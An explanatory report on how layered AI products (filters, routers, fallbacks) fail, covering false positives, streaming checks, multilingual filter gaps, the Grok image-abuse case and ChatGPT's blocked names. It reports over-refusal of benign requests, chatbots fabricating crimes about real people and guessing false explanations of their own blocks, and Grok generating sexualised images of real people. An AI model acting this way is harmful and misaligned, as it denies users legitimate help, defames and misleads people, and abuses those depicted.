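# Failures of AI systems built from stacked models and content filters

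## The parts of a deployed AI system and how they can fail

A deployed AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a language model with a good deal of other software. The language model writes the answers. The developer adds filters that check requests and answers, often a router that picks among several models, and sometimes a weaker model in reserve. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) described ChatGPT as "a stack of AI models and content filters". A product built this way is a stacked system, and a layer is any part of it that can change, block or redirect a request or an answer. A stacked system can fail even when its language model works well, because the fault may be in a filter, the router, or the way the parts fit together.

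### One request, step by step

Suppose a person uploads a photo of their blood test results and asks what the raised liver values mean. The path below combines parts that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in their own products. Any one product may lack some of these parts or have them in a different order.

The request first goes through an input filter. A content filter is any layer that decides whether text or images may pass, and the two main kinds are blocklists and safety classifiers. A blocklist is a fixed list of names or phrases that stops any request or answer containing one of them. A safety classifier is a smaller model that scores a request or answer for harmfulness. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, classifiers run on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says they check everything the model reads,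 including files, web search results and stored memory. Either the typed question or the lab report can therefore trigger a block.

A router then chooses which model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".

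The chosen model, called the base model here, writes the answer. Researchers often use "base model" only for a model that has had no safety training. In this report, the developer has trained the base model to refuse some requests, so it can turn down the request itself.

Output filters check an answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the fullest public description of them. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, activation classifiers monitor numerical patterns inside the base model. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. Every conversation also goes through a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether the content touches biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts the response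 into a list of threat types and blocks the high-risk ones. For example, a question about liver values might well trigger the fast classifier, but the reasoning model should let the response through.

The user may see an answer, a refusal, an error message or a fallback response. In a fallback, the system sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable 5 falls back to one of Anthropic's Opus models, which has its own filters, and the user gets a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The blood-test question could easily have triggered a fallback in the summer of 2026, before Anthropic loosened its biology filters that August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) lists interpreting lab results among the everyday questions that should fall back far less often after the change. In the company's tests, the change cut biology fallbacks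 by about 85%.

### Errors, thresholds and robustness

The blood-test question is harmless, so a filter that treats it as harmful has produced a false positive. A false negative is the opposite error, in which a filter lets a harmful request or answer through. A filter that uses a safety classifier gives each request *x* a score *s(x)* and acts when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that score at or above *t*, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that score below it. Lowering *t* catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. To reduce both rates at once, the developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

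Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At release, Anthropic said the safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with false positives must have been lower. For a different kind of product, *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports false-block rates below 1% and false-allow rates below 2% in production, across various AI agents. Small rates can still affect many people, since blocking 1% of a million harmless requests a day means 10,000 wrong blocks a day.

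A false refusal occurs when a harmless request gets no answer, whichever layer caused it. When the blood-test question falls back to Opus and gets a decent reply, the filter has produced a false positive, but there is no false refusal. The base model can also cause a false refusal with no filter involved. On one set of benign biology prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking refused about 30% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the newer models, refused about 1%.

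Robustness is the ability to keep working as intended on inputs and conditions the designers did not foresee. Security researchers mostly use the word for resistance to attack, but a system can lack robustness even when no one is attacking it. For example, a blurred photograph of a lab report is a new kind of input for a classifier that was tested only on short typed questions.

### Why developers add layers

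No large developer relies on training alone to make a model refuse harmful requests, most obviously because trained refusals leave gaps. In OpenAI's tests with requests built to defeat the model's training on cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and its successor Astra refused 91.5% (*Path to Astra*, 2026). These hostile tests tell us little about how often ordinary conversations go wrong. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds that recent research also concludes that training alone is not enough.

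Filters are quicker to change than the model. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also produced more false positives on routine coding and debugging. Separate filters also let a company sell one base model in two forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations.

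The general argument for layers, called defence in depth, is that one layer may catch what another misses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if layer *i* misses a harmful request with probability *mᵢ*, and the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product *m₁* × *m₂* × … × *mₙ*. Two layers that each miss one harmful request in five would together miss one in twenty-five. The same work remarks that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps.

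The assumption that layers fail independently is weak. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but figures in the same system card suggest that independence is hard to achieve. On a deliberately difficult cybersecurity test set, the GPT-5.6 monitor caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt, 79.8% from the response and 80.6% overall. If both checks faced the same cases and missed independently, about 5% would have slipped past both, but 19.4% did. The same monitor made both checks, so it is unsurprising that they tended to miss the same cases. Layers of different design may do better, though measurements gathered in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) show that they can also miss the same cases.

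Adding layers can block more harmless requests, because each request must pass every layer. Four filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless traffic would together block almost 4% if their mistakes were independent. They would block less in total if they made mistakes on the same requests. A developer who makes the layers fail independently therefore gains protection but also annoys more users.

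### Four kinds of failure

The failures of stacked systems fall into four rough kinds.

1. A harmless request is blocked. In late 2024 ChatGPT broke off any conversation in which one of a handful of personal names came up.
2. A harmful request passes every layer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found ways through GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of its testing, and OpenAI then worked to close the ones it reported.
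3. Layers interact to produce a result that none gives alone. In an experiment for *The Price of Safety* (2026), four defences wrapped around an AI agent's memory cut one component off from the stored data, and that component failed on every question until the researchers fixed it.
4. The system silently gives a worse answer. The day after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the router had broken for part of the previous day and that the model had "seemed way dumber", as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported.

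These kinds of failure overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its coding product's system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. InfoQ (2026) reported that broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, which Anthropic attributed to the new line "in combination with other prompt changes". This was an interaction failure, and it was also silent, since users saw only somewhat worse code.

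A silent failure is harder to find than a blocked request, because a user who gets a mediocre answer may blame the question. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the share of misrouted requests rose from 0.8% to 16% at the worst hour, after a routine change elsewhere in the system. Notifying users removes much of the problem. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, it acknowledged in *Cyber Safety* that only a test version of one program told users about it, and said the other programs would follow within days. After the GPT-5 router failure, Altman also promised to show more clearly which model was answering, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced.

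These failures differ from errors by the base model, such as invented facts. ChatGPT once claimed that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. That was the base model's error, while the filter that later stopped conversations containing his name was a second fault in a different layer. Ars Technica found that the name caused no trouble for software developers who accessed OpenAI's models directly. Running the base model by itself can help distinguish the two kinds of fault, because an invented fact will usually remain when the other layers are removed, while a filter's false positive will disappear. The test is less clear when the system falls back to a weaker model, which may invent something that the stronger one would have got right. In that case, the error results from both the base model and the stack.

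A base model can perform much better than the assembled system, meaning all layers running together. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards in place. The lower score reflects what a member of the public could get out of the model much more than what the model knows about science.

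### Changing one part changes the rest

Engineers knew about this kind of problem well before chatbots. "Technical debt" is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that building software quickly creates later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to Google's experience with machine learning. Its best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In ordinary software, a programmer can isolate a component and improve it on its own, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so changing one input can alter how the model uses all the others.

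Sculley and colleagues also saw that improving one part of a system can make the whole worse. Models often work well together because they make errors on different inputs. The same applies to filters. For example, if a base model wrongly answers ten of 100 harmful requests, a filter that catches those ten but misses twenty of the others lets no harmful answers out, because the model refuses those twenty. A better filter that misses only five requests, all among the ten the model answers, lets five harmful answers reach users.

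The 2015 paper argued mostly from experience. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) defined the problem and demonstrated it. They call an improvement self-defeating when a better upstream model makes a downstream model worse even after engineers retrain the downstream model. Their test system resembled part of a self-driving car: one model estimated depth from a pair of camera images, and others used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the depth model cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Yet after the detectors were retrained, one car detector's precision score fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and the matching pedestrian detector's from 34.4 to 27.6. The damage depended on the detector's design, since a second pedestrian detector's score on the same measure stayed level.

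Car and pedestrian detection got worse for different reasons. The new depth model was more accurate on near objects but less accurate on far ones, and most cars were far away. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved, but the detector had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose depth estimates had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the decline disappeared. Retraining every downstream model is therefore not always enough, and developers also have to find out which errors affect the next model.

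By 2026, technical debt in AI systems had become a small field of research. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and classified 31 types of such debt, many of which stay hidden until they spread from one part of a system to another. The car experiment applies only partly to chatbots, where a filter more often blocks an answer than passes numbers to another model. But a chatbot's filters can still depend on its base model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because internal patterns differ between models, so a new base model requires new classifiers.

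## Choosing what each filter reads, and the gaps that remain

A filter can judge only the text or images that reach it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the filtering system on Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, runs both the prompt and the model's answer through a set of classifiers. Developers can also place filters at other points, but each placement leaves some content unchecked.

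### Before the model answers

A filter uses the least compute when it reads only the user's latest message. A classifier can read a few dozen words before the base model starts, and blocking the message then saves the compute needed to write an answer. But a message like "now do the same for the second one" gives the classifier almost nothing to judge.

A filter that reads the whole conversation has the missing context, but the amount of text it processes grows quickly. In a conversation of 20 turns with 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), a filter that reads only the latest message processes 10,000 tokens in total. A filter that rereads everything at every turn processes 500 + 1,000 + … + 10,000 = 105,000 tokens. Longer input also contains more passages that might cause a false positive. The developer can limit the filter to the last few turns, but then it misses anything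 earlier.

Uploaded files are hard to filter mostly because of their size. A 300-page document may run to 150,000 tokens, as much as several thousand typed questions. Images need either a classifier trained on images or a model that first describes the picture in words, but a filter that reads only the description misses whatever it leaves out. A filter also has to consider the picture and the request together, because each can look harmless on its own. Changing a person's outfit is an ordinary request for a fashion sketch but may be abuse when the picture shows a classmate.

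Tool results, such as web pages or database records, arrive after the input filter has approved the user's request. If the developer does not filter them separately, the first chance to catch anything harmful in them is when the answer is filtered. Filtering every tool result, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, slows the system down. An agent that makes 40 tool calls and waits 0.2 seconds for a filter on each one takes eight seconds longer. A block may also confuse a user who never saw the page that caused it.

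### Checking an answer as it appears

A filter has the most context when it reads the finished answer, and a sentence that looks dangerous halfway through may turn out to be a warning. But at 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write, and a user who has to wait for the check sees nothing until then. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) names this delay as the main drawback of checking only complete answers. Chatbots usually stream their answers instead, showing the text as the model writes it.

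Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and a classifier checks the answer every 100 tokens. If harmful text begins just after one check, up to two seconds of it (roughly 75 words) will appear on screen before the next check can block it. More generally, harmful text can be visible for up to *n/r* + *d* seconds, where *n* is the number of tokens between checks, *r* the writing speed and *d* the time the classifier takes to run.

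Checking every 25 tokens instead of every 100 shortens the interval between checks from two seconds to half a second, but it takes more computation if the classifier has to reread the answer from the beginning each time. On a 1,000-token answer, the classifier would process 5,500 tokens over ten checks and 20,500 over forty. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* avoids this by processing each new token once, as the base model produces it. Its developers trained it on 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses with labels on individual tokens, because training only on complete answers gives a classifier few examples of partial ones.

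*SentGuard* (2026) holds the text in a buffer and checks it after each sentence. The classifier works on one sentence while the base model writes the next, so the user barely notices the check. Stopping early also saves computation. The base model wrote between 64 and 451 fewer tokens on average, depending on the test set, than it did when the complete response was checked. At 50 tokens a second, 451 tokens take about nine seconds to write.

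A filter can also read a partial answer and predict whether the rest will be harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests such a filter. It also measures how often the filter blocks benign answers that look suspicious, an important check because predictions can be wrong. The filter's timing is hard to measure because one of the paper's benchmarks marks only the sentence in which an answer turns unsafe, not the exact token the filter should have caught.

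Whichever classifier the developer picks, the system must either hold text back until it has been checked or show it immediately. Azure offers both options. By default, users receive text in chunks that have already passed the filter. In asynchronous mode, they receive text immediately, and the application may have to remove some of it afterwards. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode where speed is critical.

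Developers notice that the safer mode slows streaming. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming toolkit, describes text that arrives slowly and "in big chunks", and passes on users' suggestion to switch the output filter to asynchronous. This works because the filter no longer checks text before it appears, which a developer trying to fix a speed problem could easily overlook.

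### Answers that disappeared

The best-known cases of a chatbot withdrawing its answers come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when users of its website or app asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the chatbot began typing an answer, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else. When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan's status, the answer vanished seconds after it was complete. These filters enforced political censorship, but a safety filter that acts after text is displayed would behave the same way.

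The withdrawals were also inconsistent. In tests for Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, one answer disappeared as soon as it was complete, but the same question in a new chat got a full answer with no error. DeepSeek immediately refused other questions. This pattern suggests at least two layers, a base model that declines some questions and a separate output filter that removes some of its answers.

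By the time an answer is withdrawn, the user has probably read it, or another program may have acted on it. As a compromise, OpenAI pauses GPT-5.6's text only when a classifier is triggered. This keeps most conversations fast, but the user still sees anything that came before the pause.

### When a filter does not run

Filters crash, time out and lose their network connections like any other software. A system that fails open continues without the filter, while a system that fails closed refuses requests or returns an error until the filter is back. If a service gets a million requests a day and its filter works 99.9% of the time, failing open lets about 1,000 requests a day through unchecked, while failing closed returns errors for about 1,000 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

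Whether a filter should fail closed or fail open depends on what it is meant to block and how much the other layers block. Failing closed makes sense for a filter against instructions for biological weapons, while failing open may be fine for one that catches swearing. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that nearly all of that model's refusals on biology tasks came from the model itself, whereas the other products it analysed relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. An outage in the moderation layer would therefore expose those products far more than Grok 4.6.

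A filter fault can also be hard to notice. In June 2024, a developer using Azure reported in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early* (Eley, 2024) that answers broke off partway when the asynchronous filter was on and the model was using the developer's own data. The answers came back complete with the default filter. The system labelled the broken answers "stop", the usual label for an answer the model has finished. A developer who relied on that label would have counted them as successes, so it is worth logging separately whether each filter ran and what it did.

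### Languages and subjects outside the training data

A filter can run without malfunctioning and still miss harmful content in a language it handles badly. Researchers often measure a filter's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items it catches and the share of its alarms that are correct into a single number, with 100 as a perfect score.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned the questions into rules for an AI assistant, and two other models wrote conversations that kept or broke the rules. The researchers then translated the material into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for five of the eight filters they tested.

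| Filter | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell far more than the smaller one's, so a bigger filter was not safer here. Both did better when the rules stayed in English, which a developer can arrange at no cost. NeMoGuard scored poorly even in English, probably because the test doesn't suit it: it applies its own fixed categories and cannot take in new rules. Some of the decline may also come from the translations, which were made with Google Translate. Native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages.

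*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which had fluent speakers correct every translation into seven Southeast Asian languages, found smaller losses. Across 20 models acting as filters, scores on prompts fell by 5.4 to 6.1 points on average, with Tamil and Burmese the worst. LlamaGuard-4, a filter from Meta, dropped from 92.6 to 84.6 on general safety topics. But these scores average performance over all possible thresholds, while a deployed filter uses a single threshold, which the developer may well have chosen using English examples.

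At a fixed threshold, the losses can be much larger. In tests for *SEA-Guard* (2026), LlamaGuard-3 8B scored an F1 of 79.5 in English and 56.6 in Burmese. Google's Model Armor fell from 47.8 to 29.2, and its false positive rate rose from 8.3% to 12.0%, so Burmese speakers got less protection and had more harmless content blocked. The smallest ShieldGemma filter scored 3.1 in Burmese, with no false positives because it flagged almost nothing.

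Subject matter can weaken a filter as much as language can. Tasawong and colleagues also wrote requests for content that breaks local laws or taboos, such as false advice about what visitors to a country should avoid. LlamaGuard-3 8B scored 56.7 on these requests in English, compared with 93.9 on general topics. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because fewer of the cultural prompts were clearly harmful, which alone lowers this kind of score. Human annotators also disagreed more about these prompts.

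Training a filter on more languages helps. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two filters built on the same underlying model. The one trained in English averaged 64.2 across languages, and the one trained on multilingual data averaged 81.7.

The base model's refusals do not always weaken outside English. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores in English and across four languages, and twelve other models lost 0.03 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were least safe in English. These included all 16 versions of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the harmful prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers found that failure to understand the Bengali explained very little of the difference.

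### The Grok image case

Harmful content also gets through when a filter's policy has no rule against it. Microsoft tells buyers in *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its model catalogue, that the model may produce categories of harm that Azure's filter does not cover. The Grok image incident a few weeks after that model's release was largely, though not entirely, a failure of this kind.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available on the social network X, on its own website and in an app. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images posted there, and many used it to undress people in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures and much of the timeline appear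 in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), from the Dutch foundation Offlimits' case against xAI and X.

xAI's terms of service already banned such images, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) listed child sexual abuse material among the requests that its safeguards should refuse. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published six weeks before the scandal, gives input-filter results only for restricted biology and chemistry, where the filter missed 3% and 0% of direct requests, respectively. Both cards describe language models, so xAI may have had other protections for images, but any such protections failed.

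xAI never publicly identified a component that had failed. News reports widely quoted an apology for "a failure in safeguards", but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) pointed out that Grok had generated it at a user's request. It was no more a company statement than any other chatbot output. X's own first response, on 3 January, blamed the users who had asked for the images and announced no fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

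The companies then made a series of changes:

- Around 4 January, xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children, including input filters that reject certain classes of request. The date comes from a letter its lawyers wrote in March.
- Around 9 January, it restricted image generation to paying users. This changed who could ask, and did nothing to filter what they asked for.
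- On 14 January, X announced a block on using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing. It applied to subscribers too, as DW reported.
- By 20 January, according to the lawyers, limits on images of real people in revealing clothing applied worldwide, on X and on Grok's website.

The changes sharply reduced the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share was about half in a sample of 20,000 images that Grok's account made around the new year, and below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the account on X, so users could get around the changes by switching to either one.

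For images of adults, most of the evidence points to a missing rule. X described the January block as a new measure, and the images became much rarer within days of the changes. xAI's terms had already forbidden the conduct, but apparently no layer enforced the ban. People interviewed for The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* said X's safety staff had repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could allow sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's own safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The Independent relayed reports that Musk had told engineers to embrace sexual features. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built".

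The images of children differ because xAI had a rule against them and said it had safeguards to enforce it. Some layer therefore either failed or did not cover image editing, but public evidence does not show which.

A filter also cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to the edit, so it has nothing to detect when the rule bans "non-consensual" images. It can more easily enforce a ban on putting any real person into revealing clothing, because the clothing is visible. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented.

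Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) reported that xAI argued in court that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. The companies' lawyers also denied that Grok still allowed such images. The judge found these positions hard to reconcile, especially since Offlimits had made a sexualised video from a real person's photograph on 9 March, the day the lawyers repeated their denial. The judge also asked why the January measures apparently left out the standalone app. On 26 March the court banned the images and set penalties of €100,000 a day for each company, up to €10 million each.

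By June 2026, the filters seemed to be helping. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers told WIRED that "undressing" images of real people had become less common since January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the British regulator's investigation of X was still open in October, with no finding yet on illegal content.

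It is harder to establish how well the filters protect children. The companies told the Dutch court that they had not tested prompts specifying underage subjects, because the law forbids such tests. The judge held that they therefore could not claim such images were impossible to make.

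## Blocking fixed names and phrases

xAI's filters apparently lacked a rule that they needed. In the ChatGPT names case of late 2024, OpenAI had a rule that was too simple. In the last week of November, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer", and within days they had found five more names with the same effect. They were Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted briber; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, law professors at George Washington University and Harvard; David Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection regulator. The filter responsible was a blocklist.

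### Where the block sat

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), when users asked "Who is David Mayer?", ChatGPT started an answer, deleted it and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Some users saw "There was an error generating a response" instead. Entrepreneur reported that users could not then type another message and could only regenerate the answer, which produced the same error.

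404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in a prompt, even when it wasn't the subject of the question. The Independent's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* reported that ChatGPT also failed when a user changed their account name to David Mayer and asked it to read out the account details.

These symptoms suggest that the filter checked the model's output. An input filter would have stopped the request before the model wrote anything, but users saw half-written answers. 404 Media also noted that the chat broke off when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. A filter that checked only prompts would have missed the name, because it appeared in its normal order only in the model's answer. OpenAI may have checked prompts as well, but an output filter alone would explain most of what users saw, since an answer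 to a prompt containing a name usually repeats the name.

The names worked normally in the developer interface and in Playground, OpenAI's site where developers try out models, so the block was part of the ChatGPT product.

Zittrain gave two more clues in an essay for The Atlantic, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). ChatGPT ran normally when his name included his middle initial. The initial would probably not have affected a model trained to avoid talking about him, but it would have prevented a match in a filter that compares characters. ChatGPT also stopped at different points, once just before his name and the next time a couple of syllables into it. This would make sense if the filter ran in parallel with the streaming text, much like Azure's asynchronous mode.

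ChatGPT's own explanations are weak evidence. It told one user that it had no restrictions on particular names, and after the fix it suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. The base model has no access to the software that handles its output, so these explanations were guesses.

### From an invented crime to a blocked name

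The failures began with the base model's errors about Hood. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the model's account, in which Hood faced four charges, three for conspiring to bribe foreign officials and one for false accounting. He supposedly admitted his guilt in 2012 and received a 27-month sentence. Reuters reported in *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) that he might sue if OpenAI did not correct the claims.

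The same week, Turley (2023) wrote in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that the chatbot had reported a sexual harassment claim against him that nobody had made. It placed the incident on a student trip to Alaska that never happened, during a job at Georgetown that he never held, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

Hood had asked for a correction, but OpenAI probably responded within weeks with a filter that stopped ChatGPT from mentioning him at all. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* recalls that a reader of the site noticed ChatGPT breaking on "Brian Hood" about a month after his legal threat. OpenAI later told Zittrain that it had made the patch in early 2023 and had left it largely unchanged since.

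The reasons for the individual entries are less certain than much of the coverage suggested.

| Name | Probable reason for the entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Zittrain | Someone at the company spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and saw fabrications | OpenAI told him |
| David Mayer | A tool flagged the name by mistake | OpenAI's public statement |
| Brian Hood | Threat to sue over the invented conviction | Reporters' inference from timing |
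| Jonathan Turley | Public complaint about the invented accusation | Reporters' inference from timing |
| Guido Scorza | Request to remove his data under EU privacy law | Inference from his own posts |
| David Faber | Unknown | Guesswork |

Ars Technica claimed in a headline that "we know why" the names stopped ChatGPT. Techdirt objected that the article offered the same speculation as everyone else's, and Benj Edwards, the Ars reporter, replied in the comments that the filter plainly existed to prevent false claims about people. Two weeks later, OpenAI largely supported Edwards's account of the filter's purpose when it told Zittrain that it omitted a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or to avoid persistent fabrications. But it would discuss only Zittrain's case, so Techdirt was right that the reasons given for most of the names were guesses.

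Lawsuits don't fully explain which names were blocked, though the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, put "defamation lawsuits" in its title for this incident. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Ars Technica got no error when it tried the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue. Walters lost his case in May 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025).

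Accounts also differ on how Hood's claim ended. Ars Technica says OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported a settlement on similar terms, which Hood's lawyer confirmed. Hood told The Courier that he had dropped the case and that cost was "a huge factor". *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* says OpenAI rejected the claim. These accounts may be compatible, since a company can deny liability and still agree to suppress some text. If OpenAI did agree to filter the statements, blocking Hood's name was the quickest way to do it.

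The block on "David Mayer" was a different sort of error. OpenAI said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) adds that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. It also describes a theatre historian called David Mayer, who spent his last years fighting travel bans and frozen payments because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used his name. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block. Many people online preferred the theory that the banking heir David Mayer de Rothschild had requested the block, which he denied.

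OpenAI had lifted the "David Mayer" block by 3 December 2024, but the other five names still stopped ChatGPT that week. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked "Who is Jonathan Turley?" several times and got the old error message each time. This appears to be the latest published test, and it covers only one name. OpenAI had told Zittrain that it planned a more refined filter, so the remaining blocks may have been removed since then, but no announcement has confirmed this.

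### How exact matching works

An exact-match filter looks for each phrase on its list as an unbroken run of characters. Most filters first convert the text and the listed phrases to lower case and standardize spaces and accents, so that "BRIAN  HOOD" matches "Brian Hood". The comparison takes almost no computing power, and standard algorithms can look for thousands of phrases in a single pass through the text.

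Streaming complicates this because a name can arrive in pieces. The filter has to store the last few characters and can detect a match only when the final letter arrives. "Jonathan Zittrain" has 17 characters, so up to 16 of them may be on the user's screen before the filter can act, which is consistent with the couple of syllables that Zittrain saw. A developer can avoid this by holding back the last 16 characters. At 50 tokens a second and about four characters per token, that delays the text by only 0.08 seconds, whereas holding text back for a safety classifier can cause a noticeable delay.

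The filter matches characters regardless of what they mean. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer. OpenAI wanted to prevent false accusations, but the filter would also block this list, which contains none.

Blocking a name can stop far more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose the name would have come up in 10,000 answers, half of them about the person who complained, and 4% of that half would have repeated the false story. The block then prevents 200 harmful answers and 9,800 harmless ones. The proportion of harmless answers rises as more people share the name and as the model improves. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that there are lots of David Mayers, and that systems that protect personal data need some way to tell them apart.

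Filters can also match part of an innocent word. In 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from opening accounts because the town's name contains a vulgar word that its obscenity filter blocked. Programmers still call this the Scunthorpe problem. The usual remedy is to match only whole words. AOL's filter would then have accepted "Scunthorpe", and an entry for "David Mayer" would not block "David Mayerson", though it would still block other people named David Mayer. Whole-word matching also misses plurals and compound words unless someone adds them to the list, and it needs extra software for languages such as Chinese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words.

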